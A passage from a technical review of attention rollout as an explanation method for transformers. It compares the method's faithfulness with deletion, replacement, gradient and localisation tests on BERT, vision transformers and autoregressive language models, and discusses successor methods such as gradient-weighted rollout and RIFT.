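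The rollout result in Chen and colleagues' study may not come from rollout. Their formula puts the first layer on the left of the product, which reverses the order that the 2020 method requires. If their code follows this formula, it combines the layers in the wrong order. Chefer and colleagues print a formula that looks the same, but theirs is correct because they number the layers from the output down.

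Agreement with human annotators measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Suppose a hate-speech classifier reacts to the name of a group and ignores the insult next to it. A faithful method would highlight the name and score poorly, because annotators marked the insult. Chen and colleagues also trained some of their models to direct CLS attention to the words that experts had marked, with only a modest effect on accuracy. This training can make a model's attention map look convincing whether or not the prediction depends on the marked words.

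### What a deletion test can show

Mihaila prefers human rationales to deletion tests for three reasons: removing words creates inputs unlike those in training, the model may compensate for a missing word by using others, and there is no ground truth for checking the test itself. These objections are sound and call for care in interpreting deletion results, but they don't justify switching to rationales, which don't measure what the model depends on.

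The unusual inputs that deletion creates can reverse a result. *ICE* (2026) compares deletion with a version that fills the gaps with retrieved text, so that the input keeps a natural length. It tested raw attention and gradients on autoregressive models, not rollout on encoders, but the same problem applies to both. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 was 86.4 percent with deletion. With filled gaps, it was 42.6 percent, while gradients reached 83.4 percent. Using only one of the two tests could therefore lead someone to recommend the wrong method. On long film reviews, however, filling the gaps gave higher win rates than deletion for most models.

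Deletion also measures more than rollout tries to estimate. Mohebbi and colleagues point out that changing an input vector also changes the attention weights, which rollout treats as fixed. A low correlation between rollout and deletion scores therefore shows that rollout is a poor guide to what the prediction depends on, but rollout might still correctly describe how content moved in the original run.

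Rank correlation is also hard to interpret because it gives the order of irrelevant tokens as much weight as the order of relevant ones. In a ten-token sentence with one decisive word, a method that always ranks this word first and orders the other nine at random has an average correlation of only 0.27 with the deletion scores. Value zeroing's 0.26 to 0.31 may therefore be a better result than it looks. Rollout still did poorly on BERT, since its correlation was slightly below zero, the average for a method that ranks all the tokens at random.

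Gradients avoid unusual inputs but are only another approximation, because they measure the effect of tiny changes to a token's vector, not of removing the token. They can also have biases unrelated to the task. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer encoder ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so no token or position carried information. Six attribution methods based on gradients or altered inputs still consistently favored particular positions or tokens. For ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favored the first position, and a more elaborate gradient method scored full stops higher than commas. Rollout was not tested. If it shared such a bias with a gradient method, the two would agree even where neither reflected the model's reasoning.

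The choice of standard has changed conclusions about rollout's successors. When gradient saliency was the standard, the measured residual path improved the scores and GlobEnc did best. When blank-out was the standard, in Mohebbi and colleagues' agreement task, the measured residual path made the scores worse and GlobEnc did no better than random. The tasks also differed, so the standard may not explain the whole reversal. Neither result alone establishes whether GlobEnc is faithful.

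### Rollout on tabular data

The transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to estimate age are also bidirectional encoders, with one token per variable. These models average the final vectors of all the tokens to make a prediction, so column scores are a natural way to summarise rollout. They compared the column scores with an approximation to SHAP, which estimates each variable's Shapley value for the prediction itself. The approximation averages gradients at points between the actual input and a sample of other people's data.

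Depending on the model's depth, the two methods shared an average of 50 to 78 percent of their six highest-ranked variables, or about three to five. This is far above chance, since the top sixes of two random rankings of 72 variables would share half a variable on average. Yet the rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero at every depth. On a synthetic dataset with 18 variables, generated with ChatGPT, the full rankings agreed moderately at several depths.

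Small differences between column scores could explain some of the disagreement. In the trained models, moving only 7 or 8 percent of the total weight would make all the scores equal, so many variables in the middle of the list are nearly tied. But rollout rankings from models trained with different random seeds correlated with one another at about 0.65 to 0.80, much higher than they would if the order below the top few were mostly noise. Rollout seems to measure something reproducible that differs from what SHAP measures.

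Biccari and colleagues did not remove variables to see how the predicted age changed, and they state that interventions would be needed to show whether the variables rollout ranks highly matter for the prediction. Without such a test, the overlap between the two rankings' top variables is encouraging but doesn't validate rollout, and their disagreement on lower-ranked variables doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

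## Tests on vision transformers

Within months of rollout's publication, Dosovitskiy and colleagues extended it from text to images. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) and used rollout to draw attention maps from the model's output back to the image. They averaged the attention weights across the heads of a large ViT, then multiplied the resulting matrices across all layers. Their short description doesn't mention the residual connection.

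Researchers still choose rollout for this purpose. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* uses it instead of last-layer attention because it follows information through every layer, and also trains the model to make its rollout map match human attention more closely. Because of this training, a convincing map doesn't show that the prediction depends on what the map highlights, as with the text classifiers trained on experts' markings.

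### Code that changes the method

The open-source repository *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)* adds two options to the 2020 formula. It can take the largest or smallest weight across heads for each pair of tokens, instead of the average, and it can set the lowest weights in each layer to zero. According to its documentation, which includes example pictures as support, these changes seem to work better in practice.

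Other libraries apply such changes by default. PnPXAI's *AttentionRollout* takes the smallest weight across heads and discards the lowest 90 percent of the results. Orobix's *vit explainability* averages across heads but also discards 90 percent. Two studies that both report "attention rollout" may therefore have used different calculations.

Taking the minimum or maximum across heads changes the attention share λ as well as the pattern. Suppose one head gives two patches the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for each patch. The minimum is 0.1 for each, so the row sums to 0.2, and the maximum is 0.9 for each, so it sums to 1.8. PnPXAI's code adds the identity matrix with equal weight and then rescales each row to sum to 1, so a row with sum s gets λ = s/(1 + s). This is 0.17 for the minimum and 0.64 for the maximum. In text encoders the measured λ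 is below 0.2, so the minimum may look better partly because it strengthens the residual path.

Discarding weights has a similar side effect. A ViT with 196 patches and a CLS token has 38,809 attention weights per layer after the heads are merged. Discarding 90 percent of them leaves 3,881, or about 20 per row on average. But the code ranks all the weights in a layer together, so some rows may lose all their weights. The rescaling then gives the tokens for those rows a λ of zero, as if they had received nothing from the other tokens in that layer.

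PnPXAI's code also places each new matrix on the right of the product. If it stores the layers from input to output, the first layer ends up on the left, which reverses the order that rollout requires.

### Removing patches and matching outlines

Two kinds of test are most common in work on images. Patch-removal tests work like the deletion tests on text. Researchers blank out parts of the image in order of score and plot the model's accuracy or confidence. If the map is good, the area under the curve is small when the highest-scoring parts are removed first and large when the lowest-scoring parts are removed first. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a good map gives a large area.

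A localisation test compares the heat map with an outline of the object. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover. Like agreement with human markings on text, this score measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Chefer and colleagues ran both tests on a ViT-base model in the study that introduced their gradient-weighted method. They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for the removal test, and 4,276 ImageNet images with outlined objects for the localisation test. The table gives their results in percent. Grad-CAM, a method designed for older image networks, weights a layer's features by the gradient of the class score. Partial relevance propagation passes the class score back only as far as the last attention layer.

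| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Overlap with outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 19.6 | 50.5 | 57.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

Rollout beat last-layer attention on all three measures, and came within about one point of the best method when the lowest-scoring pixels were removed first. It did far better here than on BERT, where it often did worse than last-layer attention. One possible reason is that a ViT's input has no SEP token to collect attention.

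### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer and colleagues kept rollout's product but built its matrices from the answer backwards:

1. Choose the class to explain, such as "cat", and give it a relevance of 1 and every other class 0.
2. Pass the relevance back through the network. Each layer divides it among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, leaving out the negative ones.
3. Rescale wherever two branches meet, as at a residual connection. If the branches contribute 1,001 and −1,000 to a sum of 1, they would otherwise receive relevances of 1,001 and −1,000. Rescaling gives each about one half and keeps the total at 1.
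4. Compute the gradient of the "cat" score with respect to every attention weight.
5. In each head, multiply each weight's gradient by its relevance and set negative products to zero. Average the heads and add the identity matrix.
6. Multiply the resulting matrices across the layers and read off the CLS row.

With G for a head's table of gradients and S for its table of relevances, the matrix for one layer is

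I + average over heads of max(0, G × S)

where × multiplies matching entries.

The gradient separates the classes. A head's output at position i is the sum of the value vectors vⱼ, each multiplied by its attention weight. The gradient for the weight from i to j is therefore the dot product gᵢ · vⱼ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output at i. It is positive if the content of patch j raises the class score and negative if it lowers the score.

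Suppose CLS gives a weight of 0.3 to a patch showing a cat and 0.3 to one showing a dog. The gradients for these two weights might be 2 and −1 for the class "cat", and −1 and 2 for "dog". If both weights have positive relevance, step 5 leaves only the cat patch in the "cat" map and only the dog patch in the "dog" map. Rollout uses 0.3 and 0.3 for either class, so its map doesn't change. Chefer and colleagues found that several versions of relevance without gradients also gave nearly the same map for every class.

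They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. In the test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first, replacing the gradients with plain attention weights raised the area from 17.0 to 18.2 percent, and using only the last layer instead of multiplying across layers raised it to 18.0. The multiplication therefore helped about as much as the gradients did.

Chefer and colleagues later simplified the method to GAE, which drops relevance propagation, in *Generic Attention Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi Modal and Encoder Decoder Transformers* (2021). However, gradient weighting doesn't give the best results on every model. *SkipPLUS* (2024) reports that GAE did worse than simpler baselines on EVA Large, a bigger vision transformer.

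### Several objects, one map

A map that can't distinguish classes should do worst on pictures with several objects. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, tested this on ViT-B/16 with images from VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday scenes. They chose images with two classes of object and removed the 196 patches one at a time. Their score is the area under the curve when the lowest-scoring patches are removed first, minus the area when the highest-scoring are removed first, so a random order scores about zero. AG-CAM and BiCAM, Su and Luo's own method, both combine attention with gradients.

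| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Rollout trails Chefer and colleagues' method by 0.07 on ImageNet, but by 0.25 on VOC and 0.22 on COCO. We would expect this pattern if the missing class information were the main problem.

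The localisation results are less consistent. On ImageNet, rollout's overlap with the outlines was 0.36 and that of Chefer and colleagues' method was 0.20, the reverse of the order in the 2021 study. The choice of threshold may explain the reversal. Su and Luo scaled each map from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.5, while Chefer and colleagues cut each map at its mean. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, one very bright patch can cause the rest of the object to be excluded. Chefer and colleagues' method highlighted only 22 percent of the object, but 91 percent of the area it highlighted lay on the object.

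In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried to measure how much of the gradient methods' advantage comes from their maps being specific to a class. Their model uses a ViT to process breast MRI scans slice by slice and classifies each scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. They tested it on 116 scans. They removed patches by blocking attention to them, which takes the patches out of the computation without adding black squares to the image. For a fairer comparison with rollout, they also averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes.

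| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
| Rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Gradient rollout, one class | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| Gradient rollout, classes averaged | 0.409 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM, one class | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Grad-CAM, classes averaged | 0.475 | 0.528 |

Once the maps no longer depended on the class, gradient rollout lost its lead on deletion and fell behind plain rollout on insertion. The comparison may slightly favor plain rollout, because the averaged versions also use absolute gradients, which count evidence against a class as evidence for it. Rollout and last-layer attention scored almost the same, so multiplying attention across layers had no measurable benefit here. The model also classified only 57 percent of the test scans correctly.

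Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods in a broader benchmark, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, and found that rollout's maps were consistently stable under small changes to the image but located objects poorly. Stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good, because a method that produced the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten methods, including rollout, on three vision transformers. It found that the usual removal tests fail to distinguish some advanced methods from random scores. These tests remove pixels cumulatively, so the lowest-scoring pixels are removed only after all the others are gone. The paper's alternative, SaCo, replaces one group of pixels at a time with the image's mean value. For each pair of groups, it adds the difference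 in their scores if the higher-scoring group had at least as large an effect on the prediction, and subtracts it if not. Dividing the total by the sum of all the differences gives a result between −1 and 1.

Suppose three groups have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and replacing them lowers the model's confidence by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. The first two groups are in the wrong order, so SaCo subtracts the difference between their scores, 0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order, so it adds their differences, 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing the total, 0.4, by the sum of all three differences, 1.0, gives a SaCo of 0.4. By this measure, using gradients and combining several layers each made attention-based maps markedly more faithful. This supports rollout's use of all layers but not its use of attention weights alone.

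*GLIMPSE* (2025) tested rollout on large vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. Rollout did worse than raw attention in both the deletion and insertion tests.

### The industrial inspection audit

Rollout's best recent result comes from *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* by Jia, Zhao and Li (2026). They trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers and paired each with the explanation method that seemed to fit it best, which was rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three. They hypothesised that a method is more faithful the more directly it uses the operations the model uses to reach its decision. They regard rollout as a direct readout of the network's routing because it multiplies the attention matrices that carry information to CLS.

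Setting the highest-scoring pixels to zero gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.211 for ViT-Tiny with rollout and between 0.432 and 0.525 for the other pairs of model and method. The test covered 594 samples per network from three training runs, and ViT-Tiny with rollout did best in eight of nine classes. But the pairs differ in both model and method. ViT-Tiny also gives a separate score to each patch of 4 by 4 pixels, while Swin-Tiny, one of the other networks, gives Grad-CAM a final feature grid of only 2 by 2.

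The comparisons within ViT-Tiny are more informative:

| Scores used for ViT-Tiny | Area when highest-scoring pixels go first |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Rollout | 0.211 |
| CLS attention in the last layer | 0.367 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

Rollout clearly found pixels that mattered to this model, and combining all the layers worked better than using the last one alone. That improvement is hard to explain by directness, because the last layer's attention is a table the model uses, whereas the model never computes the product across layers, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute about 42 percent of rollout's advantage to reading attention directly and 52 percent to combining layers, and note that the split depends on the order of the changes.

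RISE runs the model on 4,000 randomly masked copies of the image, while rollout needs only one run. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the model's confidence in its answer. RISE beat rollout easily, but the test favors it because the test also blanks out pixels.

The result did not hold under two changes to the set-up. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, the area for rollout rose to 0.693, and a convolutional network with Grad-CAM did best at 0.559. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also found that deletion rankings on a ViT depend too much on the fill value to be reliable. Zero marks areas with no wafer in these maps, so setting pixels to zero is a reasonable way to remove evidence, but blurring may leave enough of a defect for the model to recognise.

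The second change was to use MVTec AD, a dataset of colour photographs of manufactured objects, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. Rollout's area was 0.770, the worst of the four pairs, while RISE reached 0.656 on the same model. Yet rollout's maps overlapped most with the real defects, at 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the Grad-CAM maps. Rollout therefore located the defects relatively well but was a poor guide to what the model relied on.

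The contrast was similar in text encoders, where rollout agreed well with deletion on a small model trained from scratch for a single task but badly on pretrained BERT. In both comparisons, the task or the data changed along with the pretraining, and Jia and colleagues ran only one seed on MVTec AD, so pretraining is a plausible but unproven cause.

### Background patches and registers

Attention sinks also occur in vision transformers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they usually form on background patches with little information, such as plain sky. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) shows how they develop in CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match images with captions. In layers 9 and 10, a few patches attend strongly to themselves and to CLS. In layers 11 to 13, these patches receive a large part of the attention from all tokens.

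How an attention sink affects a rollout map depends on the layers below it. If every position gives half its attention to one background patch in three successive layers, then at λ = ½ about 44 percent of CLS's weight passes through that patch's position. If the patch keeps mostly its own content in the lower layers, the map has a bright spot on empty background. If it instead attends evenly to the whole image in eight lower layers, less than 1 percent of that weight stays on the patch, and the rest spreads over the image. The sink then makes the map blurry and similar for every output position. Su and Luo complain of this kind of smoothing, which makes all patches appear about equally important.

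Discarding the lowest weights doesn't necessarily help, because sinks receive some of the highest weights in the table, which are among the most likely to remain after a 90 percent cut.

Registers are extra tokens that model designers add to the input to absorb this attention. Like CLS, they don't correspond to any image patch. *LeGrad* (2025) found that registers often receive high attention weights, but that the gradients for those weights are close to zero, so changing the weights slightly would barely affect the answer. Gradient-weighted methods therefore filter out registers without a special rule.

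Plain rollout treats a large weight on a register as a large transfer of content, and traces it to the tokens the register attended to in lower layers. Any weight that ends on the register itself corresponds to no image patch, so a program has to drop it before drawing the map. Registers can thus remove bright spots from the background without correcting rollout's underlying error. They can also break existing code. PnPXAI removes only the CLS entry before arranging the scores in a grid, which fails if four registers leave 200 scores for a 14 by 14 grid of patches.

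### Windows and merged patches

Many newer vision transformers don't produce the matrices that rollout needs. Swin, the best-known example in these benchmarks, restricts attention to small square windows and shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders. It also merges neighbouring patches, so for the 64 by 64 pixel wafer maps, Swin-Tiny goes from 256 tokens to 64, 16 and finally 4.

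Rollout could still be computed with windowed attention by placing each window's attention table in a 256 by 256 matrix, with zeros between tokens in different windows, and multiplying as usual. Merging is harder to handle because a 64 by 64 matrix can't multiply a 256 by 256 one. A 64 by 256 matrix between them would make the sizes match, for instance by giving each of a merged token's four patches a weight of one quarter. But Swin combines the patches with learned weights, so equal weights would be another unmeasured assumption, like the weight of one half for the residual path.

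Swin also has no CLS token. Its classifier averages the final tokens, so rollout would have to average the rows of R instead of reading a single row. For these reasons, Jia and colleagues omitted rollout for Swin-Tiny and used Grad-CAM, which needs only a grid of features. BiCAM can handle Swin because it adds maps from separate layers instead of multiplying matrices.

Nishankar and colleagues classify rollout as undefined on every transformer in their benchmark except the original ViT-B/16, which is six of the seven. Some of these six mix attention with convolutions, which also move content between neighbouring positions, but no attention weights record this movement. Others use linear attention, which replaces softmax with a formula that needs less computation and never produces the full table of weights.

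## Tests on autoregressive language models

Most autoregressive language models, unlike Swin, compute a full attention table in every layer, so rollout can be run on them. But the causal mask causes a problem because it shifts weight between tokens regardless of the words. Abnar and Zuidema warned about this in 2020, but for several years few researchers compared rollout's scores on decoders with the effect of changing the input.

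### Early attempts

In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) tried rollout on two decoders with about 6 billion parameters each, GPT-J for text and MAGMA for images combined with text. Their own method, AtMan, weakens the attention to one input token at a time, in every layer and head, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. Rollout does not take the answer into account, so they appended the answer to the prompt and used only the rows of R at the answer's positions.

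The measure for each method was average precision, the share of its total score that falls on the words containing the answer. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, rollout reached 23.1 percent and AtMan 73.7 percent. The answer takes up only about 2 percent of a typical paragraph, so rollout did better than an even spread of scores would. But appending the answer may have helped rollout, since the answer's words could attend directly to the same words in the paragraph.

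Rollout did worse on OpenImages, a set of photographs with outlined objects, where it scored 43.6 percent against 65.5 for AtMan. The outlined object covers 56 percent of the picture on average, so a map that gave every patch the same score would have scored higher than rollout. Deiseroth and colleagues saw large artefacts at the last two image patches and suspected that the causal mask caused them. Removing the last patch from the map improved the scores but left that part of the picture unexplained.

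The mask is probably only part of the reason. Only the last patches can attend to the whole image, but repeated masking moves weight towards the first token, not the last patches. An attention sink on those patches could also have contributed.

Metzger and colleagues had published their position correction for attention flow a year earlier. They divide the flow from token m to the position that predicts token n by

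1 + (N − (n − m)) − m

where N is the number of tokens. But m cancels out, which leaves 1 + N − n, the same divisor for every token. As printed, the correction can't change the ranking. With equal weights, the flow grows with the number of positions from the token to the answer position, counting both, so dividing by that number would have made the scores equal, as they intended.

Their software may not follow the printed formula, but the bias remains in their results. In GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, the first token contributed most to the flow whatever the input. They suggest that DialoGPT learned from short Reddit messages to attend too much to the first token. The causal mask is a simpler explanation, and it also accounts for the result in GPT-2. Their evidence for the method consists of examples, and they ran no deletion test. In one example, when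 GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is" with "doctor", the flow shifted strongly towards "profession".

### Replacing words in 576 prompts

Jin and colleagues compared rollout, attention flow and their own method, RIFT, with the effect of replacing words in the prompt. They used three Qwen3 models (a base and an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion) and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The prompts came from four tasks:

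- Single-hop lookup: given a list of entries like "river: M", the model must return the letter stored under one key.
- Two-hop lookup: a key leads to a word, which in turn leads to a letter.
- First-value recall: each key appears twice with different letters, and the model must give the first one.
- SQuAD: the model must copy a one-word answer from a Wikipedia paragraph.

In each prompt they scored 12 tokens, some relevant to the answer and some not. They replaced each token with a random one of the same kind, such as an unused letter for a letter, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the correct answer. They repeated this with a second random replacement and averaged the sizes of the two changes. Replacing like with like keeps the prompt natural, which avoids one of the main objections to deletion tests. The effects were still noisy, as the average rank correlation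 between the effects of the two replacements was only 0.59 to 0.71 in the nine sets of 64 prompts.

Jin and colleagues first expected another measure, effective resistance, to work best. It treats the attention network as an electrical circuit and lets current spread over all routes. It failed in exploratory tests on other prompts, while scoring each token by its single best route did well. They froze the code, the sample sizes and a decision rule before computing any replacement effects for the final test. The rule required RIFT to beat rollout, attention flow and simple closeness to the answer position in every dataset, with a 95 percent confidence interval above zero. This makes it unlikely that they chose the winning measure after seeing the final results.

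### Scoring a token by its best route

RIFT starts from the same matrices M as standard rollout, with λ at one half, but treats each entry as the conductance of a wire. The wire's resistance is 1 divided by the entry, and the resistances along a route add up. A token's score is 1 divided by the resistance of its easiest route to the answer position. The algorithm finds this route for all tokens at once:

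1. Above the top layer, set the remaining resistance to zero at the answer position and to infinity everywhere else.
2. Move down one layer. For each position j, take every position i that can read from it, add 1/Mᵢⱼ to the remaining resistance at i, and keep the smallest sum.
3. Repeat down to the input, then divide 1 by the value at each token.

This takes about L·n² steps, like computing a single row of rollout. Rollout differs in step 2, where it would multiply Mᵢⱼ by the value at i and sum over all i.

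In the earlier three-token decoder with even attention and two layers, the easiest route from the first token stays in place in layer 1, with a resistance of 1, and jumps to the answer position in layer 2, with a resistance of 6. The total resistance of 7 gives a score of 0.143. The same kind of route from the second token has a resistance of 7⅓ and a score of 0.136. The first token scores 5 percent higher than the second, whereas rollout gives it 35 percent more weight. The extra route from the first token through position 2 no longer adds to its score.

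A single weak link gives a route a low score, because an entry of 0.01 adds 100 to the resistance. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that information about the words travels along a few strong routes, while the many weak ones mainly reflect position.

### What the replacements showed

The table gives the average rank correlation between each score and the replacement effects.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the answer |
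|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop lookup | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| First-value recall | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 |

RIFT scored between 0.52 and 0.68 across the nine datasets. Rollout ranged from about 0.03 to 0.37, and no baseline exceeded 0.37. All 27 comparisons required by the rule favored RIFT. On SQuAD, which had 64 prompts for each of the two models, RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 tokens in 115 of the 128 prompts. Rollout did so in at most 13 of the 64 prompts for each model, compared with about 5 for a random order.

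Rollout mostly ranked tokens by position. Its correlation with inverse distance to the answer was between −0.91 and −0.54, so it strongly favored early tokens. The replacement effects were almost unrelated to position, with correlations between −0.19 and 0.12.

The bias toward early tokens grows with depth, as the path-counting proof suggests. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the attention matrices of only the first two layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, later tokens tended to get higher rollout scores, with a correlation of 0.59 between position and score. With all 28 layers, the correlation was −0.66.

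Attention flow was even more extreme, ranking the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts in the Qwen3 models. This happens because content from a token can only move to later positions, so it must enter the answer position through last-layer connections from the token's own position or a later one. The flow therefore can't exceed the combined capacity of those connections, and in the instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model it equals that limit. Each step to an earlier token adds another connection to that total, so the score rises whatever the words are.

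Most of RIFT's success comes from separating relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. On the lookup and recall tasks, simply marking which tokens belonged to the relevant records gave correlations of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. Rollout failed even at the easier job of separating the two groups.

As with encoders, how well rollout does depends on the standard used to judge it. When Jin and colleagues used gradients instead of replacements as the standard on the lookup and recall tasks, rollout matched or beat RIFT for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in the mixed layout, where a block of unrelated prose preceded some of the records. Gradients measure sensitivity to tiny changes in a vector, so replacements seem the better test of which words an answer depends on.

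For the token containing the answer, the best route jumped directly to the answer position in at least 94 percent of prompts in every dataset. In both 1.7-billion-parameter models, the jump was usually at layer 20 on the lookup and recall tasks. The model might read out the answer at this layer, but Jin and colleagues did not test this by intervening there. RIFT also favors direct jumps by design. Staying in place has a resistance of at most 2, while a jump with an attention weight of 0.1 has a resistance of 20, so a route with two jumps is best only if both have high attention weights.

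Of the 576 prompts, 448 were synthetic. No prompt had more than 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The SQuAD results cover only questions that the models answered correctly. Jin and colleagues tested only standard rollout, with no correction for position, so their results don't show how well the correction Abnar and Zuidema recommended would work.

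### Why the figures for rollout differ

Other studies of decoders also found rollout weak, but reported very different numbers. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 350 questions from a later version of SQuAD. It measured how highly each method ranked the answer words by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Rollout scored 0.147, barely above the 0.113 for random scores. AtMan scored 0.315, and AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network, scored 0.565.

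Their own method, MACS, scored 0.601. In each layer, it takes the highest attention weight across heads from the predicting position to a given input token. It then multiplies these values across layers, with a minimum for each value so that one layer with little attention to the token doesn't erase its score. Because MACS doesn't trace routes through other input tokens, it avoids adding up many weak paths, as RIFT does. Lan and colleagues blame this adding up for rollout's diffuse maps.

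They also removed tokens from the input and measured how much the model's answer changed. Each method's result is the overlap with the original answer after removing the lowest-scoring tokens, minus the overlap after removing the highest-scoring ones. Rollout scored 0.082, AtMan 0.055 and AttnLRP 0.323. The difference between rollout and AtMan is within the uncertainty, so AtMan showed no clear advantage over rollout on this test, although it was clearly better at locating the answer.

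*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution methods on 2,000 passages, each joining part of a story to a science text that answers a question. A method's score is its total weight on the relevant words in the science text minus its total weight on the story part. On four decoders (GPT-J and versions of LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5), rollout scored lowest of ten methods, between −0.39 and −0.52.

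This result is hard to interpret because a method could score badly either by favouring early tokens, since the story comes first, or by having no information about which tokens matter. If the story makes up half of the passage and the relevant words a tenth, equal weight on every token gives −0.4, about the same as rollout.

The positive scores in the same comparison are also puzzling. Pramanik and colleagues state that each method's weights sum to 1 over the passage. Their own method, HETA, gives no negative weights, so its score can't exceed 1, but they report scores of 4.25 to 5.10. The published definition must omit some scaling, so we can't judge the size of HETA's lead.

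HETA itself contains a form of rollout. It multiplies rollout weights by the lengths of the value vectors to get a gate for each token. The gate scales both the curvature of the model's output with respect to the token and the change in the output when the token is masked. A token with a gate near zero therefore gets a score near zero, even if masking it changes the answer.

| Study | What the score measures | Rollout | For comparison |
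|---|---|---|---|
| Deiseroth and colleagues | Share of weight on the answer words | 23.1% | Equal weights about 2%, AtMan 73.7% |
| Lan and colleagues | Ranking of the answer words | 0.147 | Random 0.113, MACS 0.601 |
| Jin and colleagues, SQuAD only | Correlation with replacement effects | 0.32 | Random 0, RIFT 0.68 |
| Pramanik and colleagues | Weight on evidence minus weight on story | −0.39 to −0.52 | Possible range −1 to 1 as defined |

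The first three rows all use questions from versions of SQuAD but measure different things. A few large weights on the answer words can raise the first score considerably even if most answer words rank low. Lan and colleagues also used each method's best result from any step in generating the answer, which raises the score of a random ranking too. Only Deiseroth and colleagues put the answer in the prompt.

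Jin and colleagues cite a more favorable result from the HETA study, which found an agreement of about 0.5 between rollout and patching, a method that tests a token's influence by replacing vectors inside the model. They suggest that rollout did worse on their own prompts because the relevant record could be anywhere in the text, so rollout's bias toward early tokens didn't help.

### Sinks in encoders and decoders

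Rollout also did badly on BERT, which has no causal mask, so the mask can't be the only problem. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* plotted rollout for three decoders (Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2) alongside the three encoders discussed earlier. In the decoders too, nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens. In Llama, the main one was the marker that opens the text. Decoders thus have sinks as well as a causal mask, and when the sink is the first token, both shift weight towards it.

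The same study splits rollout according to how many times a path passes through attention instead of following the residual connection. For two layers, the product expands to

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + (A₁ + A₂) + A₂A₁

The terms stand for no attention step, one step and two steps. In a 28-layer model at λ = ½, an average path contains 14 attention steps, and paths with three or fewer have about 14 millionths of the total weight. At λ = 0.2, the average is 5.6 steps, and paths with three or fewer have about 16 percent of the weight. Standard rollout therefore consists almost entirely of long paths, and in the plots, sinks become more pronounced as paths get longer.

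*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* tested how much information about the text each part contains by training a small network to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from the attention maps alone. The table shows the percentage of words that the network linked to the correct word in the sentence.

| Input | Qwen2 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 50.5 | 44.2 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
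| One-step paths only | 63.6 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 81.3 |

Using only one-step paths is equivalent to averaging the attention matrices over all layers. This average was more informative than rollout in every model, so multiplying the matrices hid information that the individual matrices contained. The loss was largest in BERT, which again shows that the mask isn't the only cause.

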